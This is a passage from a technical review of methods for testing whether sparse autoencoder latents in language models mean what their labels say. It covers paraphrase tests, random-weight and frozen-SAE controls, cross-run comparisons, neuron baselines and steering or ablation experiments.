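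Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often active latents drop out when a text is paraphrased, using SAEs trained on GPT-2. They grouped the latents by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Of those nearest to it, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. Rare latents were affected most. When K rose from 32 to 128, the average chance that a rare latent stayed active on a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50, while changing the number of latents in the SAE made almost no difference. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before encoding them, so the figures may differ for an SAE that encodes one token at a time.

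This problem probably doesn't explain the failures that Gemini found. Gemini paraphrased the texts that activated each latent most strongly, where the latent is usually far above any cutoff, and a paraphrase counted as a failure only if the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. The problem matters more for a researcher who paraphrases ordinary activating passages and records only whether the latent is on or off. That researcher should also record the latent's score before selection.

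Small additions can have a similar effect. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives switched off between 20% and 60% of these latents in most cases. Both sentences contain the word "shovel" and the idea of a shovel, so neither a word detector nor a semantic latent should have changed. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had already used some of the information. Most of the lost latents had scores close to zero rather than strongly negative ones.

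A paraphrase test needs a baseline. We can add an adjective or clause to the same passages, leaving the cue and the meaning in place, and count how often the latent switches off. If it switches off 30% of the time, then switching off on 90% of paraphrases is evidence that the latent detects the cue, but switching off on 35% is not.

### Matched pairs and translations

Matched pairs can also keep a word fixed while changing its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) does this with words that have two senses, such as "bank" in river bank and savings bank. Depending on the layer and the SAE, only 18% to 33% of the latents that were often active on a word were active at similar strength for both senses. The share was about the same in an SAE four times as large. Most of the latents therefore depended on more than the word itself. They may have depended on neighbouring words rather than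 meaning, because a sentence about a river also differs from one about savings in its other vocabulary.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible. They cover 13 grammatical phenomena, and the study sets aside 20% of the pairs for testing. Such pairs leave few other differences for a latent to detect, but they are available only for properties that a small edit can change, and it is much harder to turn good reasoning into bad reasoning by changing one word.

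Cues can also lie in the layout. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looked at latents that separated good from bad reasoning written by a language model. Removing the lexical content barely changed the separation, while text length, whether a block was closed, and whether the answer was in a box together recovered most of it. Much of the apparent difference in quality was a difference between finished and unfinished solutions. Inserting words into web text wouldn't reveal a latent that responds to a boxed answer, so the four versions of a passage should also include complete, correct solutions without the box and wrong solutions with it.

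Translation changes nearly all the words in a text while keeping its meaning. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares each English sentence with its translation and selects the latents whose average activations differ most, because these follow the language rather than the content. Someone looking for semantic latents would instead select those that are active on both a sentence and its translation but inactive on unrelated sentences in either language.

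A latent that fails a translation test may still respond to meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found many latents that respond to a particular language, mostly in the middle and late layers of the model. Such a latent might respond to an idea across many English wordings but not in other languages. The "living room" latent that was inactive on the French translation could be of this kind, or it could detect the two English words. Testing it on English paraphrases, such as "lounge" or "the room with the sofa", would distinguish these possibilities.

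## Running the same tests on random controls

A latent can pass a test because of something the model learned or because the test is easy to pass. To tell which, researchers run the same test on a control that has learned nothing, or much less. If 75% of the control's latents pass, a pass multiplies the odds of a learned meaning by only 1.33 (1 ÷ 0.75), even when every latent with a learned meaning passes. That raises a probability of 50% to 57%. If 5% of the control's latents pass, the odds can rise twentyfold, which would raise the same 50% to 95%.

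The choice of control depends on the question:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A language model with random weights | Does the pattern depend on what the model learned? |
| A trained model that receives random noise instead of words | Can the test fail at all? |
| An SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values | Does the pattern depend on what the SAE learned? |
| A second SAE trained from a different random start | Does the latent depend on the starting point? |
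| The model's own neurons | Does the SAE give clearer units than the model already has? |

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

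- *Trained.* The ordinary model.
- *Step 0.* The model as its developers saved it before any training.
- *Re-randomised.* Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- *Re-randomised except embeddings.* The same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, and the matrix that scores the next token.
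- *Noise control.* The trained model, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so the word "papers" looks different each time it appears.

The comparison used 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each latent, then judged whether marked tokens fit the label, which is called the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the AUROC curves of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The noise control shows that latents can fail this test, but latents from a network that has learned nothing still pass it.

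Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Researchers who test labels on a small model may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for larger models. The evidence comes from a single family of models, however, and a sample of 100 latents would miss small differences in the average.

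How researchers randomise the weights also matters. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely on reconstruction measures than the step 0 model did, probably because they kept the scale of the trained weights. A control with weights of the wrong scale may look different from the trained model for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Why random weights leave readable latents

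A random network still processes real text. In all three random versions, a token starts from the same vector every time it appears, and a trace of that vector remains in the residual stream through the layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single word, and a label that names the word will predict the latent's activations well. The noise control removes this consistency, which is why its latents are so hard to label.

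Heap and colleagues print examples of this. A latent from a step-0 model is active on "papers", whether the passage concerns essays, abrasive papers or vehicle documents. Another, from a fully re-randomised model, is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes people or entities with authority over something, a theme the labelling model apparently made up to connect the three.

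Random weights may also preserve structure that spans many tokens. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions change but the amounts do not, so an SAE can still be trained to find the same few components. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network: data with this sparse structure and Gaussian noise. SAEs needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise before the data passed through the network, but only slightly less afterwards. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

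The label "the word *papers*" is true of a latent in a random model, because the word is a real regularity of English. The control undermines the further claim that the pattern reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues likewise conclude only that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that there is nothing extra to find.

A researcher with a candidate "reasoning" latent can check it by repeating the whole search on the random model. If the best latent there separates reasoning from web text with an AUROC of 0.90, and the best one in the trained model reaches 0.93, the separation mostly reflects the vocabulary of the two sets of texts. A paraphrase test should distinguish the models better. In a fully re-randomised model, "wait" and "hold on" start from unrelated vectors, and the model has learned nothing that links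 them both to the idea of correction. A random model that keeps the trained embeddings is a weaker control for this test, because training may already have placed related words close together.

### Counting the tokens behind a latent

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that told trained and random models apart. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its top contexts, then calculated how widely the total was spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total that falls on token i, the entropy is

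H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits. One with 80% of its activation on "wait" and 20% on "hold" has about 0.7 bits, and one with its activation spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, since its latents were active on an arbitrary mixture of tokens. High entropy is therefore only interesting in a latent whose label also scores well. Among individual latents in the random versions of the largest model, those with higher entropy had worse labels. The trained version also had some latents with both high entropy and good labels.

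These are the best candidates for semantic latents, but entropy can't confirm them. A latent for eight stock phrases of correction could have high entropy and an excellent label. A latent for "the" in physics texts has an entropy of 0, even though its activation depends on the subject. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and say that it doesn't directly measure abstractness. It takes little compute, though, and a value near zero is a good reason to look for passages where the same token leaves the latent inactive.

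### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

The model can also stay as it is while part of the SAE is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several types on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared each with three restricted designs:

- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
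- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared the designs on four measures, including explained variance, interpretability and probing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs. Interpretability is the label's accuracy in a detection test on 100 passages. Probing measures how well a single latent classifies examples as having or lacking a concept, such as positive sentiment, using the latent that differs most between the two groups.

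Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. The researchers use training to select which latents to edit, then replace those latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

The paper's headline comparison between the restricted designs and the fully trained SAE is 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single restricted design produces all these figures. The table gives the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

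| Design | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, and the editing figure comes from the one with a soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen SAE also scored within two or three points of the fully trained SAE on interpretability.

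Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate these results with the word "match". They made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing, though many of the gaps are small. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

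Some of the ties on causal editing are uninformative. The score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, every design, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Editing clearly worked only in the setting reported in the table.

The researchers also read the contexts of the best-scoring latents among the 200 they had sampled from each design. Some, from soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs, had themes that look learned, such as time expressions about future events and deadlines, measurements and quantities, or words for kindness. The researchers chose these latents for their high scores, so they are evidence that such latents exist but not that they are typical.

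A random encoder direction can have a theme because tokens with similar uses already tend to have similar activation vectors in the model. These vectors form clusters, and a direction that points towards one cluster will have its highest values on the tokens in that cluster. Among 73,728 random directions, some will point towards a cluster that a reader can name. But only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so most random directions did not yield a good label.

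### What a partly frozen SAE still learns

A latent's label describes when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. In both designs with a restricted decoder, the encoder trains freely, so the activation patterns are learned. Good labels for these latents therefore can't show that random activation patterns are readable.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. If r is the starting direction, a latent can move to

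d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. A soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the allowed distance of a given concept is far below one in 10³⁰⁰. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough to do well on their tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The probing and editing scores are hard to explain if they depend on each decoder direction closely matching a concept.

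The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three restricted designs alongside any new SAE and comparing them with it separately on each measure. The frozen encoder is the most relevant design for checking a single label, because its activation patterns are random apart from the thresholds. If a label scores 0.85, the researcher should check what share of frozen-encoder latents score at least that much with labels written in the same way.

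### Synthetic data with known features

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and synthetic data can show whether an SAE that does this well has also learned the right latents. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation vector by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

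When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, but it still explained about 67% of the variance, as did the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

Features in text are not equally common, so the researchers also varied their frequencies from about three in a million to 6%. All four SAE types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

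The result suggests that a latent labeled as a rare concept may instead be a direction that helps reconstruct several other concepts, even when the SAE's overall reconstruction is good. However, the synthetic features were independent of each other, unlike those in language, and the results depended on the type of SAE. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not appear on real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs also did about as well as fully trained ones. We therefore don't know how many true features an SAE recovers from a language model.

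### Other training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

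SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the ordinary activity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

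Latents with more counterparts tended to have better labels, but many latents without one were readable. One was labeled "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", and the label scored 0.91 in the detection test. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

A latent with no counterpart in the second SAE may still follow a real regularity. The second SAE may have divided the same material differently, say into one latent for licences and one for court documents, or used its latents for other subjects. The researcher can check by running the second SAE on the passages that activate the first latent and seeing which latents are active. If two latents cover the passages between them, the SAEs differ only in how they divide the concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one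 useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This weakens claims such as "the model has no latent for deception" more than it weakens any one label.

Finding the same latent in a second training run mainly makes it less likely that the latent is an accident of one run. It doesn't show that the latent has a meaning. A detector for a common word like "wait" is likely to turn up in run after run because the word keeps appearing in the data.

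The second SAE must have a different random initialization, because two SAEs with the same initialization could have similar decoder directions without having learned the same features. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues examined, the decoder directions were still near their initial values after 10% of training, when reconstruction was almost as good as it would get. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random initialization.

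### Raw neurons as a rival

A model's neurons are a different kind of baseline from random controls, because training shaped them. If neurons pass a test as often as latents do, the latents may still have meanings, but the SAE hasn't made the model easier to interpret.

Early comparisons heavily favoured SAEs. In the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's feedforward layers describe its activity as sparsely as SAE latents do, and used these neurons to trace which units cause a behaviour.

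In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In November, researchers at Anthropic separately reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The share of readable neurons depends heavily on who is judging and how. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The network hasn't changed, so the difference comes from better tools and a different standard. The blogger thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable either. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier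 Anthropic study in which people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of ordinary neurons, and for 60% in a model designed to make neurons easier to read.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as one job for a neuron. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that two or three meanings in the same neuron should count as a single group, because the network probably treats them as similar. Neel Nanda objects that this is too loose, and he has a point, since a reader who looks hard enough for a unifying idea will often find one. But some of Cammarata's interpretations led to predictions that could have failed. One neuron was active on "pr" and also on encoded strings in web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words.

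Even if the 90% figure holds, it measures whether one rule describes a neuron's activity, and that rule may be about form, like the V-shaped contour or the spelling "pr". The audit would also be easier to interpret if readers had judged a model with random weights the same way, without knowing which model they were looking at.

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that people may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The same applies to SAE latents. A researcher who already has a well-tested label for a latent can still compare the latent with neurons with little extra work, by ranking the neurons of the same layer on the same labelled passages and giving the best few the same rewriting tests. If a neuron also passes, the label is still valid, but the SAE wasn't needed to find it.

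## Checking whether the latent changes what the model does

All the tests so far concern the text that goes into the model. They can show that a latent responds to corrections of earlier statements, but not that the model uses the latent when it generates text. The latent's response depends on its encoder weights, and its effect on the output depends on its decoder direction.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the direction each latent reads and the direction it writes. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B the average was about 0.8, with a dip to about 0.55 in the early layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was much lower throughout. A latent can therefore write a noticeably different direction from the one it reads. Strong activation also doesn't guarantee a strong effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt,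 2026) cites a footnote on this in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. There, a latent's activation predicted the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate that took the latent's effect on the output into account.

### Ablation, clamping and steering

To find out what a latent does, a researcher changes it and watches the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use clamping, which fixes a latent's activation at a chosen value α:

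1. Encode the activation vector x, reconstruct it, and store the reconstruction error.
2. Replace the latent's activation f with α.
3. Decode, add the stored error back, and run the rest of the model.

The other latents and the error cancel out, so the new vector is

x′ = x + (α − f)d

where d is the decoder direction. Ablation is clamping to zero, which subtracts f·d. Steering usually skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the direction, c·d, to every token. The table applies all three to latent A from the made-up example with three neurons, where x = (3.4, 1.2, 0), d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and f = 2.9.

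| Operation | New vector when f = 2.9 | Change on a token where the latent is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (1.66, −1.12, 0) | none |
| Clamping to 10 | (7.66, 6.88, 0) | adds 10·d |
| Steering with c = 10 | (9.4, 9.2, 0) | adds 10·d |

Ablation changes only the tokens on which the latent is active, so it tests whether the model relied on the latent in that text. Steering tests how the direction can affect the output, including in texts where the latent would never be active. Steering with a negative c differs from ablation because it can push the model past the point where the latent is off, into a state that no activation of the latent could produce.

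### Choosing the strength

The same steering strength is a much larger change in some models than in others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set theirs according to the typical length of the activation vectors, which was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, 772 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A strength of 10 is more than a quarter of the vector's length in Llama and less than 1% of it in Qwen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, instead multiply a latent's highest activation by a factor, so a factor of 1 is a value that the latent reaches on real text.

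Weak steering does nothing and strong steering ruins the text, but between those extremes the output doesn't always move steadily toward the labelled concept. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a latent labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", using the prompt "My favorite sport is". The model chose baseball without steering, soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. Steering with a latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8. Each result is a single generated text, so the choice of soccer at strength 1 may be ordinary variation between samples.

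Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each latent on 20 instructions. To avoid inflating the score by picking the best of many tries, they repeatedly chose the strength on some of the instructions and scored it on the others.

### What a successful intervention adds to a label

If steering with a "coffee" latent makes the model write about coffee, its decoder direction can push the output towards coffee. This rules out the possibility that the latent is active around coffee but has no effect on what the model writes. The result also doesn't depend on which corpus supplied the top contexts. But it doesn't show that the latent responds to the idea of coffee rather than the word.

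Ronge and colleagues give examples that show the difference. They suppressed three latents of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the continuations:

| Label | Prompt, in brief | Unsteered | Latent suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | At a funeral, five people lowered the | coffin | casket |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | A photographer adjusts settings to change the | exposure | way a picture looks |
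| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Part of a Swedish breakfast, grown mainly in Brazil, is called | 100% Arabica coffee | 100% natural |

The latent in the top row responds to the letters "coff", which appear in both "coffee" and "coffin". A researcher who tested it only on prompts about drinks would see coffee disappear and accept the label. On the funeral prompt, suppressing the latent removes the spelling but leaves the meaning, because the model uses a synonym. The same happens with the photographer, whose text goes on to discuss shutter speed and aperture. In the bottom row, the subject changes to vitamins and protein. That fits a latent for the subject of coffee, and Ronge and colleagues also found this latent active on German and Japanese text about coffee.

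It takes little extra work in any suppression test to look at what replaces the missing word. If the model says the same thing in other words, the latent probably controls wording.

Amplifying a cue detector can change much more than one word, because each word the model writes becomes context for the next. Making a few formal phrases more likely can make a whole answer formal, and amplifying a detector for "wait" can make a model check its work.

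A steering success may add little evidence that a latent is semantic. In an invented example, a latent has a 50% chance of being semantic after the rewriting tests. A semantic latent steers as its label implies 50% of the time, since many latents steer badly, and a cue detector does so 40% of the time. A success then raises the chance that the latent is semantic to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 45%. Steering is much more informative about whether the latent has any effect at all. Even for that question, the test needs a control, since SAEs with partly random weights sometimes edited facts as well as fully trained ones did.

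### One latent at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually steer one latent at one strength, which can hide what its direction does. They therefore vary the strength, steer several latents together, and compare the results with those from random directions. They call the combinations a steering grid.

One latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top contexts typically opened with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. Steering with this latent was tested on eight questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is sentient, with 12 answers generated per question at each steering strength.

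| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers a standard detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying a latent that promotes disclaimers should produce more of them, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. However, most of these answers soon began repeating their own phrases. Only 12 of the 96 avoided repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

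In Gemma-2-2B-it, suppressing the latent for disclaimers and comparisons with humans at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers. All the answers then used a collective "we", up from 5.6%, and their vocabulary was as varied as before. The drop in disclaimers is what the label implies should happen when the latent is suppressed, and the switch to "we" may be the model's next most likely way of answering such questions. Qwen's result contradicts the label more directly but comes from damaged text, so neither model provides clear evidence against it.

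The study also doesn't show how common such switches are. As expected, answers used more philosophical vocabulary as the strength of a latent labelled "humans creating art" rose. For one labelled "metaphysical questions", that vocabulary vanished at +1,000 only because 88.9% of the answers had become loops or jumbled words. The researchers then screened 50 latents with a rule they had fixed in advance, using 12,000 generated texts. The rule picked out one candidate, which they rejected after reading the answers, and missed the disclaimer latent. They attribute this to Qwen, which starts repeating itself at the strengths needed to change its voice.

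### Three latents suppressed together

Because other latents can make up for a missing one, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed the disclaimer latent in Qwen together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of the three at −500 left unrelated tasks intact, including a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three at −500 produced recipes with a normal layout but meaningless codes in place of ingredients and quantities. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of the 12 recipes.

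Steering with three latents at once also moves the activations further than steering with one at the same strength. The sum of three unit vectors has length √(3 + 2s), where s is the sum of their pairwise cosines. Here the cosines are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length is √3.656, or 1.91. Steering with all three latents at −500 therefore moves the activations about as far as steering with one at −955. For a fair comparison, the researchers steered with the philosophy latent alone at −1,000 and with 50 random directions at the same strength. All of these made the activation vectors 50–60% longer and turned them by about 50 degrees.

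They ran similar comparisons on two other models. The table gives the share of damaged answers:

| Model and measure | Three latents | One latent | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, meaningless codes | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B, loops and other breakdowns | 58.3% | 0%, with a smaller total push | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, loops and other breakdowns | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

Pushes of the same size in random directions do less of this damage in all three models, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. In Qwen, though, they still cut vocabulary variety by about a third, as much as the single latent did. The evidence that three latents do something one cannot is weaker, because the results for one and three overlap within sampling error in Llama and marginally in Qwen.

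The researchers conclude that Qwen needs at least one of the three latents to fill an answer with sensible content. They checked this against five other sets of three latents, all active on ordinary answers, and none of the 360 resulting answers contained the codes. But the standard detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of these answers as broken, compared with 4.2% for the original three, so the original set is unusual in the kind of damage it causes, not the amount. The method also added a negative push to every token of a recipe, whether or not the latents were active there. If a philosophy latent is inactive on recipes, ablating it would change nothing, and the damage would come from a state the model never enters on its own. Ablating all three on the same prompts would show whether the model uses them for cooking instructions.

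### Damaged text that passes for fluent

Steering has worked only if the steered text is still coherent, and the usual checks for coherence are lenient. The detector in the tables flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. A text that repeats the same sentence of ten different words ten times passes all three rules.

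Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total, and compared it with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. When they amplified the three latents together in Qwen, 88.9% of the recipes and other practical answers contained philosophical vocabulary, and the detector flagged none of the answers as broken. But their lexical diversity was only 0.35 times that of the unsteered answers. The latents had mostly filled the answers with repeated phrases, though a researcher relying on the detector would conclude that they had turned recipes into philosophy.

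Another common check asks how probable the steered text is according to the unsteered model. This check favours repetition over a real change of voice, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. Steering doesn't always cause repetition, though. In Llama, amplifying a latent for encyclopaedic talk about AI added that style's vocabulary to 50–80% of practical answers without reducing diversity. The researchers had no human ratings to calibrate their measure, so people should still read a sample of the steered texts.

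### Judging a latent by the tokens it promotes

Liu and Deng look for a latent's role in the model's weights, without running any text. They start from the list of tokens that its decoder direction promotes. A latent counts as semantic if this list passes three tests:

- *Spelling.* The ten most promoted tokens should resemble one another. For each pair, the similarity is 1 minus the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Trust" and "distrust" differ by three edits out of eight letters, so they score 0.625.
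- *Embedding similarity.* The model's own vectors for these ten tokens should point in similar directions.
- *Concentration.* The entropy of the scores for the 100 most promoted tokens should be low, so that the latent favours a few tokens decisively. The cutoff for Gemma-2-9B is 0.55, and an even split between two tokens would already give 0.69.

Each cutoff was the median for one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and was applied to all the other layers.

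| Model | Average share that passes | With looser cutoffs | With stricter cutoffs | Change across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 50.4% | 9.9% | High early, low in the middle, high late |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 50.5% | 10.0% | High early, low in the middle, high late |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 33.4% | 6.9% | Near zero early, over 50% at the end |

The shares depend too much on the cutoffs for us to estimate from them how many latents are semantic. The pattern across layers hardly changed when the cutoffs did, so it is more reliable. The difference between the models probably comes from their design. Gemma uses one matrix both to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so an early latent that activates on a word also appears to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices. When Liu and Deng compared its encoder weights with the matrix for incoming tokens, many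 early latents passed, but almost none did after the first third of the model.

To check that promoted tokens matter in practice, they ablated up to 100 passing latents in each of 16 layers, on the text that activated each latent most. This typically changed the score of the token that the latent promoted most by 0.8 to 7.1. Ablating a failing latent with a decoder direction of similar length typically changed the same token's score by 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favours the passing latents, because it uses a token that they promote. The change in the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary is a fairer measure, and it was also much larger for the passing latents.

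"Semantic" has an unusual meaning here. One latent that passes promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exc", which have similar spellings but no obvious shared meaning. Another promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", which are related in meaning. The method doesn't use a latent's top contexts, so it can reveal a group like this even when those contexts seem unrelated.

Reading contexts finds latents that this method misses. A latent that responds to errors in code may promote no particular token, and one that promotes "wait", "actually" and "sorry" would do badly on a spelling comparison, although these words serve a similar purpose. Some latents also act through attention, which moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng calculated that 53.8% of the latents in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama have directions that would concentrate over 95% of some attention head's attention on ten other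 latents. Ablating such a latent changed the next layer's attention far more than ablating a matched one. The contexts of an attention-directing latent might suggest a clear topic, but neither they nor its promoted tokens would show this role.

### Whether steering works well enough to be useful

A latent can have a correct label and still be a poor tool for controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The overall score is

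3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. With ratings of 1, 2 and 2, that answer scores 1.5.

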